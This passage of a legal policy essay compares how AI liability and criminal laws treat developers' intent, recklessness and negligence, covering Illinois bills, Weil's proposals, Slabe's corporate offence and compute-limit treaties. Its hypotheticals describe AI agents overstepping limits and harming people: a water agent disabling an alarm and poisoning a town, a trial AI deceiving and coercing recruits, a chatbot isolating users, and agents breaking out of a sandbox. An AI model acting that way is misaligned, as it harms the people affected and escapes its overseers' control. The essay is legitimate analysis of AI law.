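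Lior's point about intent is correct, but it makes SB 3444 sound more generous to developers than it was, because victims could also have succeeded by proving recklessness. The bill did not define "recklessly", so in a civil case they might even have succeeded by showing that the danger was so obvious that managers should have seen it. The more serious objection is that the liability shield would have left victims to bear their losses from carelessness, however bad, unless they could prove recklessness or intent.

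### The hundredth death

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs water-treatment plants. The developer has published a safety protocol that includes tests of how the agent handles chemicals. An engineer's mistake in the testing software causes the most important test to run on an old version of the agent. The results look fine and nobody notices the mistake. In an Illinois town, the agent turns off an alarm to meet a cost target and then releases far too much of a chemical into the water supply. A hundred people die, and nobody else is seriously hurt.

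A human operator who did this would probably be guilty of a crime, so the deaths are a critical harm. The developer is careless but not reckless, because no one there knew the test hadn't worked. For simplicity, suppose a court would award $5 million for each death.

| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 99 people die | $495 million | $495 million |
| 100 people die | $500 million | Nothing |

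The hundredth death would save the developer $495 million. Legislators presumably chose a high threshold so that companies would still pay for ordinary accidents, but a company that can afford to compensate 99 families can still afford to after one more person dies. A cap on total liability would have protected developers from ruin without reducing what they owe when more people die. The families could still sue the town's water company, which the shield didn't cover, but that company may have had no way to discover the mistake and probably has much less money.

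They could also argue that the developer had not "adhered to" its protocol, since it had never run the promised test on the agent it sold. The argument is good, and it shows that the conditions might have helped some victims. But a developer could have avoided it by promising only "appropriate testing" in its protocol, since the same mistake might not have breached that promise.

Suppose the engineer discovered his mistake a week before release and emailed his manager, who decided that repeating the test would take too long. The developer then looks reckless and loses the shield. Whether it paid $500 million or nothing would depend on that email, so its lawyers would have a strong reason to discourage such emails. Under ordinary negligence law, the email would still be damaging, but the developer would have to pay even without it.

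### Anthropic's bill and the one that passed

Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would bar a large developer from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", roughly an unreasonable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. That standard depends on whether the risk was reasonable, not on whether the managers noticed it. The developer of the water-treatment agent might have breached it, though a court would have had to decide how likely the disaster had looked before release.

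As introduced, SB 3261 required companies to plan for the risk that a model would kill or injure a child, and to report such incidents. Munis reports that the bill would also have made developers liable for those harms, but the introduced text did not do so. It let the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, or $50,000 from a large chatbot provider, and none of that money would have gone to the families. But the bill gave developers no immunity, and Illinois courts generally treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, so it might have helped families who sued under ordinary law.

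Neither bill passed. SB 3444 never received a vote, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Legislators passed a third bill, SB 315, which became law in July. IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The law requires risk assessments, incident reports and, from 2028, yearly independent audits. It gives victims no new right to sue, but they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

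The politics of AI liability have changed quickly. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a federal liability shield for developers that disclosed how they trained their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025). By October 2026 the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). That month Representative Lori Trahan put forward a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for new federal safety rules that would leave companies liable to people they harm even if they had complied with every rule (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026), which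 is almost the reverse of the bargain in SB 3444.

### Extra damages for recklessness

Compensation covers what the victim lost. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant and deter others, and in most American states a claimant must prove malice, recklessness or something similar to get them. The developer that missed its own testing mistake would therefore owe compensation but probably no punitive damages. If its manager had known about the mistake and ignored it, the families could ask for both.

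A defendant's state of mind can also affect the amount of damages, as it did in the *Exxon Valdez* case. In 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about eleven million gallons of oil. Exxon had left the ship under a captain it knew had a drinking problem. A jury found the company reckless and awarded $5 billion in punitive damages. In 2008 the US Supreme Court reduced this to $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages, partly because Exxon had not acted maliciously or mainly for profit. The ruling applied only to maritime law, but an AI developer that skipped a safety test to beat a rival to market would find it harder to argue that it had not acted mainly for profit.

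English law is more reluctant to punish people through damages. Since 1964, its courts have mostly limited "exemplary" damages to oppressive acts by officials and to defendants who expect to profit from their wrongdoing by more than they would owe in compensation. A developer in London that recklessly harmed someone would usually owe only compensation.

Weil thinks even American punitive damages are too narrow for AI, because some harms would be so large that nobody could collect compensation for them. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and no court will hear a claim after human extinction. He calls such risks uninsurable. Because a developer will never have to pay for them, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to reduce them.

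In 2024 Weil proposed making developers pay for these risks when a smaller harm occurs. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. A court can compensate them for their injuries, which are serious. But the accident also shows that the developer released a system it couldn't control, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have done far worse. Weil would let courts award punitive damages for near misses like this even if the developer was neither malicious nor reckless.

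Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million, which the developer will never pay. If there is also a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same flaw, punitive damages for that accident should be $1 billion, because a one-in-ten chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $100 million. The developer would then have the right incentive before release, even though it would probably never have an accident. Weil would concentrate these awards on accidents that developers could best prevent with precautions that also reduce the risk of disaster.

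This changes the purpose of punitive damages. Courts normally use them to express condemnation, which is why they ask about malice. In Weil's scheme, punitive damages would work more like a price for imposing risks on other people, so they need not depend on what the defendant was thinking.

The main practical difficulty is that a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Experts' estimates of extinction risk differ more than a thousandfold, and the award would rise or fall in proportion. It could also exceed what the company could pay. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and the court valued each life at $10 million, the award for a single accident would be $80 billion.

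American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the victims of the smaller accident lost $20 million between them, Weil's $1 billion would be fifty times as much. A 1993 case gives him some support, because the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much more harm. But in 2007 the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. Weil's proposal depends on the danger to those people, so it would probably need new legislation, and even then might not survive a constitutional challenge.

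### Intent in Texas, knowledge in Tennessee

Some state legislators have also written mental states into rules about how companies may build AI.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, uses an intent standard. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or other crimes. It also bans systems made with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory effect alone does not prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company can't correct. A company generally has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, so companies have less reason to avoid testing.

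Few developers are likely to break the Texas rule, since hardly anyone builds a chatbot to encourage suicide. The families who have complained about chatbots mostly describe products that companies designed to be engaging and that harmed vulnerable people.

Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) went much further. It would have made it a crime to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things. Some were plainly harmful, such as encouraging suicide or homicide, but others included giving emotional support, acting as a companion and simulating a human being. Each would have been a Class A felony, which carries at least fifteen years in prison and is the same grade as second-degree murder in Tennessee. Victims could also have sued for $150,000 or their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

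A knowledge standard would have worked badly here. A developer that trains a chatbot on human conversation knows that it will sound human and comfort people who are upset, but rarely knows that it will encourage a particular user to kill himself. Prosecutors could therefore have easily proved the offence for ordinary friendliness but would have struggled to prove it for the tragedies that prompted the bill. National Law Review made a related criticism, that the bill would criminalise mainstream features of nearly every major chatbot.

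Tennessee legislators replaced the proposed felony with a request for a study, which became Public Chapter 1066. The *Research Plan* (2026) from TACIR, the state's advisory commission on relations between levels of government, sets a January 2027 deadline for the final report. The only chatbot restriction Tennessee passed that session bars chatbots from being presented to the public as qualified mental health professionals.

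### "The objective, or the effect"

The European Union's AI Act does not always require intent. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm.

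A defence lawyer could argue that "purposefully" requires intent, so a system's techniques may not be purposefully manipulative if no one meant it to manipulate anybody. But that reading would give the words "or the effect" little meaning. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its makers intending it, and that lack of intent does not automatically excuse them.

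Suppose a company that wants only to sell subscriptions trains a companion chatbot with a reward for long conversations. The chatbot learns to tell lonely users that their relatives don't really care about them, because this keeps them talking for longer. Hundreds of users cut off their families, and several harm themselves.

| Rule | Before the company notices | After it reads the chat logs and changes nothing |
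|---|---|---|
| Texas: intentionally aiming to encourage self-harm | No violation | Probably no violation, because it still has no such aim |
| Tennessee's original bill: knowingly training AI to do a listed thing | A crime already, because the product is a companion | The same crime; also training it to isolate users, if it trains the chatbot again |
| EU: objective or effect | Probably a violation | A violation, and probably a larger fine |
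| Ordinary negligence | Liable if a careful company would have noticed | Liable, perhaps with punitive damages in America |

The Texas rule protects the company even after it learns that its chatbot is encouraging self-harm. A prosecutor would have to argue that the company kept the chatbot's behaviour *in order to* encourage self-harm, when the obvious motive was money.

Laws based on intent and laws based on effect also require different evidence. A regulator in Texas would want design documents and internal messages. A European regulator could build much of its case from conversations, by comparing how users behaved with this chatbot and with others, and would not have to show that any executive intended the effect. Effects-based rules are therefore better suited to behaviour that nobody chose, which is common in AI systems.

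Effects can be hard to prove. Some chatbot users who quarrel with their families would have done so anyway, and lonely people may be more likely to use a chatbot in the first place. Good advertisements change behaviour too, so a court has to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation. Intent helps here, because a company that sets out to deceive people has gone beyond persuasion even if it does so badly. The EU rule covers either the objective or the effect, but an objective alone is not enough unless significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

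An effects test also exposes careful companies to liability. A developer might test its chatbot for months and still miss a pattern that appears only among a few hundred lonely users. The EU deals with this largely when it sets the penalty, because authorities must then consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

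That factor might be a minimum requirement for a fine. The EU's data-protection law also lists intent and negligence among the factors in a fine. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, that regulators could fine a company under that law only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but did not have to show that its managers knew about it. If the court reads the AI Act the same way, a company that took every reasonable precaution could be ordered to withdraw its chatbot but not fined. The Act explicitly allows the Commission to fine makers of general-purpose models only for intentional or negligent breaches.

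### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

California and New York mostly avoid the question of mental state by requiring developers to take specific steps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework for their frontier models, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The Illinois law follows the same pattern, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the shared template as effectively a national standard.

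Enforcers of these duties rarely have to prove a mental state. A developer that never publishes its framework has broken the law whether it refused to or was just disorganised. State of mind still matters in some cases. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that doesn't monitor its models may have nothing to report.

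A developer can comply with these laws and still do something very dangerous. If a developer has followed its own published framework, California does not prohibit it from carelessly causing a catastrophe, or even from recklessly risking one. The penalties are also small for a company with revenue in the billions. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the maximum under the state laws at between $1 million and $3 million. For the hundred deaths from the water supply, an ordinary negligence claim would be a far greater threat to the developer than any of these statutes.

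The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). When the sponsors published an outline in November, Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, instead emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026: *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

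The SAFE AI Act's liability clause would reverse the usual role of intent. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's best defence to a hacking charge was that nobody at the company had wanted them to. Under the clause, that fact would help to show that the break-in was the kind of event for which a developer must pay. The clause would also cover the water-treatment agent, whether the developer had been careless, reckless or neither, unless the final text added a requirement of fault.

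The clause's reach would depend on whose intention counts. If a customer orders an agent to attack a rival's website, the customer intended the attack but the developer didn't. Congress could make the developer liable for such attacks too, or limit the clause to actions that neither of them wanted. The narrower version would cover agents that break out of tests and leave the harder question of misuse to ordinary law.

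## Rules that do not depend on the developer's state of mind

The SAFE AI Act's liability clause reflects a wider view that intent and recklessness are the wrong tests for a technology that could kill millions of people. Courts usually examine a defendant's state of mind after the harm, which is too late if the harm is extinction. They are also slow. The case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour, lasted about seven years, during which a frontier developer could release dozens of models.

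A sincere developer can also do as much damage as a malicious one, because good intentions do not make a system safer. The proposed alternatives range from making developers pay for all the damage they cause to banning large training runs.

### Paying for damage without fault

In 1860 contractors built a reservoir for John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, without sealing some old mine shafts beneath it. Water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held in 1868 that he had to pay, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped. American courts developed similar rules for activities such as blasting with dynamite. A person who keeps a tiger is also liable for injuries it causes, even if the cage was well built.

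Slabe explains that Gabriel Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals. OpenAI would then have to pay Hugging Face for the damage its agents did, even if its sandbox was a reasonable precaution.

The main advantage of strict liability is that it gives even careful developers a reason to reduce risk further. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution that a court would call reasonable, and its new agent still has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage. Under negligence law, the developer would pay nothing for an accident. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $20 million, so it has a reason to look for new precautions, or to hold back a product that would earn only $10 million.

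An American court could adopt Weil's rule without new legislation, but only by stretching existing law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer that has warned its shareholders of existential risk could hardly argue that ordinary care makes its work safe. It could argue that AI is in common use, although very few companies train frontier models. Copying a company's private code may not count as physical harm, so a legislature would probably have to extend the rule to hacking.

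Strict liability also can't make a company pay more than it has. Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap is now about $16 billion. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $150 billion. The cap helps get money to victims quickly but does not reduce the danger. Weil's separate proposal on punitive damages is meant to deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for.

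### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Civil liability depends on somebody suing. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI but partnered with it to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. He also argues that civil damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns what the company did. After a conviction, a court could order the company to withdraw a model or run a safety programme under supervision.

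He therefore proposes a new corporate offence, based on section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

In Slabe's version, a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Running a system internally would count as deployment, so the offence would cover accidents during testing. The defendant would escape conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

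Slabe's offence is broader than the fraud offence because it does not require anyone to have a guilty mind. Section 199 requires a fraud, so someone must have had one, even if only a junior salesman. Under Slabe's offence, if an agent deleted a university's climate records, the lab would have to justify leaving the agent connected to the internet against its safety lead's advice, whether or not the chief executive had opened her message.

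Slabe says this is in substance a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. He thinks the company should bear the burden because it has the evidence. English courts would probably accept a reversed burden for an offence that only a company can commit. In 2002 the Court of Appeal upheld a rule that makes employers prove they did everything reasonably practicable to keep people safe, partly because nobody could go to prison for the breach.

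He concedes that such offences rarely produce convictions, and expects the main effect to be on how companies behave. A British case from 2018 suggests that juries can be demanding. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about thirty staff, discovered that a manager had arranged bribes and reported it to the police. Prosecutors charged the firm with failing to prevent bribery. It argued that a business of its size needed only simple controls, but the jury convicted it. Convicting a firm that had reported the bribery itself might discourage AI companies from disclosing their accidents.

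As worded, the proposed offence applies only to a defendant who both developed and deployed the system. It would not cover a hospital that carelessly gave another company's agent control of its drug supplies, because the hospital deployed the agent but did not develop it. Like strict civil liability, the offence also applies only after somebody has suffered harm.

### Limits on computing power and research

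A limit on training can apply before a dangerous system exists. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to impose one worldwide. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to a 2025 book by two of the institute's leading figures, sets out similar rules in more detail. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

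| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The government must report the run in advance, and an international agency may monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the agency's council approves an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are very low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the banned amount, and training gpt-oss-120B took roughly five times. Anyone could download both models for free in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

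Monitoring chips makes the rule enforceable. The draft treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be in a declared building under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about two weeks to reach the reporting level and about four years to reach the banned level. Someone with a smaller cluster could therefore break the rules eventually, but not quickly.

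A limit on computing power alone would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, which is close to some published estimates. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then fit under the 10²⁴ limit in about four and a half years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it is one reason their agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

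A research ban is much harder to write as a bright line than a rule about chips, which an inspector can count, because someone has to judge whether an idea advances towards superintelligence. The proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. Investigators would very likely end up asking what the researchers were trying to achieve, which would bring intent back into a system designed to avoid it.

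Limits that change quickly also cause problems for criminal law. Under the draft treaty, the agency's director-general could immediately lower the computing threshold in an emergency and keep it there for up to thirty days without the council's approval. A run that was lawful when it started on Monday might be over the limit by Friday. It would be fair to order the lab to stop, but not to prosecute it for what it did before the limit changed.

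### The House of Lords and the chatbot offences

Another approach is to punish whoever supplies a harmful product. On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted, against the government's wishes, to add chatbot offences to the Crime and Policing Bill. Their sponsor, Baroness Kidron, told peers about Sewell Setzer, an American boy who killed himself after a companion chatbot encouraged him to. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she complained that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so a family has no perpetrator to pursue.

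Text printed in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* made it a crime to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces certain content, including illegal material, language promoting terrorism and, for users under 18, content whose "intent or effect" was to keep them talking in a harmful or coercive way. Failing to assess a chatbot's risks was also an offence. The maximum sentence was five years.

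The amendments were much closer to Slabe's proposal than to true strict liability, although Parallel Parliament records that Lord Clement-Jones, who supported them, called them "strict offences". He was partly right, because the main offences stated no mental state. But defendants could escape conviction by proving that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users an accessible way to report bad content. People testing a chatbot to check that it complied with the law had a separate defence. A company's directors and managers shared its guilt only if they had consented to the offence or connived at it, which normally requires knowledge.

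They were also badly drafted in places. Read literally, the main offence required only one forbidden answer among a billion. Lord Davies of Gower asked whether liability would fall on the software engineer, the employee who pressed "publish", the senior managers, the investors or the chief executive. He also asked whether Apple would be guilty for listing a chatbot in its App Store (Parallel Parliament). The words "create, supply, or otherwise make available" could have covered most of these people. A junior engineer would then have had to prove that she took reasonable steps, even though she probably had no say in whether her employer wrote a risk assessment.

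The Commons rejected the offences on 14 April. According to Parallel Parliament, Dame Caroline Dinenage argued in the debate that safety should be built into chatbots from the start, since nobody waits for an aircraft to crash before thinking about its safety features. Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, agreed with the aim but said regulation was "more effective and proportionate" than criminal law for chatbots. She added that regulation would also apply to foreign companies and cover products that the amendments missed, such as image generators and AI toys. Two days later the Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the amendments, according to UK Parliament's voting record.

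Instead, ministers took the power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots and promised a progress report by the end of 2026. In June they said they would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026).

Regulation does not entirely avoid mental states either. The Online Safety Act largely defines illegal content by reference to criminal offences, many of which require intent. Lord Clement-Jones warned that a chatbot might fall outside the Act because it has no guilty mind, and he wanted the new regulations to remove any need to prove human intent for AI-generated content.

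### Should a ban name the disaster or the ingredients?

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the corporate lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025), criticised proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever humans can.) Hernandez argued that a ban defined by an outcome can't apply until that outcome has happened, and by then nobody would be left to enforce it.

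The phrase "could lead to extinction" describes a danger, and courts can judge a danger in advance, as they do with explosives. The difficulty is proving it, because no expert can demonstrate that an unfinished model could kill everyone, and a company's lawyers would always find another expert to disagree.

Hernandez proposes strict liability for dangerous "precursors", such as an AI's ability to copy itself, gather resources or deceive people systematically. Hernandez warns that if safety advocates don't define these precursors, politicians will fall back on computing limits, which companies will learn to get round. The proposal is based on nuclear law, which uses precise figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

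But those figures are the approximate amounts from which somebody could make a bomb, and international inspectors use them to decide how closely to watch, not as bans. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosive devices without defining them. Some of the post's other examples are also less strict than they look. American export law can impose civil penalties for an honest mistake, but it reserves prison for wilful breaches. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security only if it was at least negligent.

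In the comments beneath *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, one reader objected that most serious proposals already limit computing or chips. Hernandez conceded that the original claim was probably too broad and that a chip limit is at least workable. Another reader said that campaigners can demand a ban in five words and leave the details to the statute, as happened with the 1994 US assault weapons ban, which listed particular models and features. A third thought this a poor precedent because many of the listed features were cosmetic and equally deadly hunting rifles stayed legal.

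Some readers wanted a ban that starts out too broad and shrinks as knowledge improves. One suggested banning every system that nobody has verified to be incapable of becoming AGI. Someone objected that the same logic would treat a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon until proved otherwise. The answer was that regulators could exempt classes of obviously harmless things, just as they could exempt anything built to a 1925 design from a ban on nuclear weapons. This is reasonable for old software, but every new model would still be banned until someone verified that it couldn't become AGI.

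A lawyer in Tokyo objected that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its rules vague and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, so honest firms know roughly what is allowed. Hernandez doubted that this would work elsewhere, because multinationals could move their most dangerous projects abroad.

Vague rules are far more acceptable for tax bills than for prison sentences, because people need fair warning of what is criminal. A mental-state requirement can make up for some of the vagueness. If the law punishes only people who knew they were working towards what it forbids, a researcher who honestly misjudged an unclear boundary would not be punished. TsviBT (2024) noted in *What could a policy banning AGI look like* that murder trials already depend on intentions and beliefs that nobody can observe, so a ban on trying to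 build AGI need not be impossible to apply.

### What is lost without a guilty mind

In 1986 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a pharmacy that had supplied drugs on forged prescriptions, although nobody suggested that the pharmacy should have spotted the forgeries. The rule may have made other pharmacists more careful, but it made a blameless business guilty of a crime. The unfairness would be much worse if the penalty were twenty years in prison instead of a modest fine.

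Convicting careful people also weakens the message of a conviction. If a lab could be guilty after doing everything right, the public would learn little from its conviction. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability partly for this reason.

He also worries that strict liability would deter useful work. It usually applies to activities with narrow benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, so society loses little if the law discourages some of them. AI might produce medicines and much else, and a developer that had to pay for every accident but received only part of the benefit to society might hold back systems that would do more good than harm. Supporters of strict liability can answer that this matters less when the possible accident is a catastrophe. That is persuasive for the most capable models, but not for a small company's software for reading X-rays.

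Bright-line rules are unfair because they treat a harmless weather model above the limit more strictly than a dangerous hacking model below it. Exceptions help, and the draft treaty would allow them for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But to apply an exception, someone has to decide what a project is really for.

### Using a limit to prove knowledge

American export law suggests how to combine the two approaches, with civil penalties for any breach and prison only for people who break the rules wilfully. An AI law could do the same with a computing limit:

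| What happened | What the authorities must prove | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A run went over the limit by mistake | The size of the run | A civil fine and deletion of the model |
| The lab's AI seriously harmed someone | The harm and its cause; the lab may prove that it took reasonable care | Conviction of the company |
| A manager knew that the run was over the limit | The size of the run and the manager's knowledge | Prison for the manager |

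Suppose a lab tells the regulator that a training run will use 8 × 10²³ operations, and it actually uses 3 × 10²⁴. If a faulty counter caused the error, the lab still pays the fine and deletes the model. If the records show that a manager watched the total pass 10²⁴ and let the run continue for three days, she knowingly broke the law. The prosecutor can prove this with the lab's own report, the training logs and the bill for computing time, without an expert on superintelligence. If the Sanders and Casar bill required knowledge, the prosecutor would have to prove that the manager knew her model would exceed human abilities "across most domains", which would be far harder.

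The draft treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Governments can agree to this presumption among themselves, but after *Sandstrom v. Montana* an American criminal court could not tell a jury to presume intent. A legislature can avoid needing the presumption by making it a crime to knowingly exceed the limits.

Intent is also useful against people who stay just inside the limit. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a separate crime to split up a transaction to avoid the report. A similar offence for AI would cover a lab that divided one large training run into several small ones to escape the ban. Each run would look lawful by itself, and only the lab's intent would make the division a crime. This would address much of Hernandez's worry about companies that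 follow a rule's wording but ignore its purpose.

None of this would convict the managers of a lab that honestly stayed below the limit but still built something dangerous. Strict liability would make their company pay for any damage, and under Slabe's offence the company would have to prove that it had been careful.
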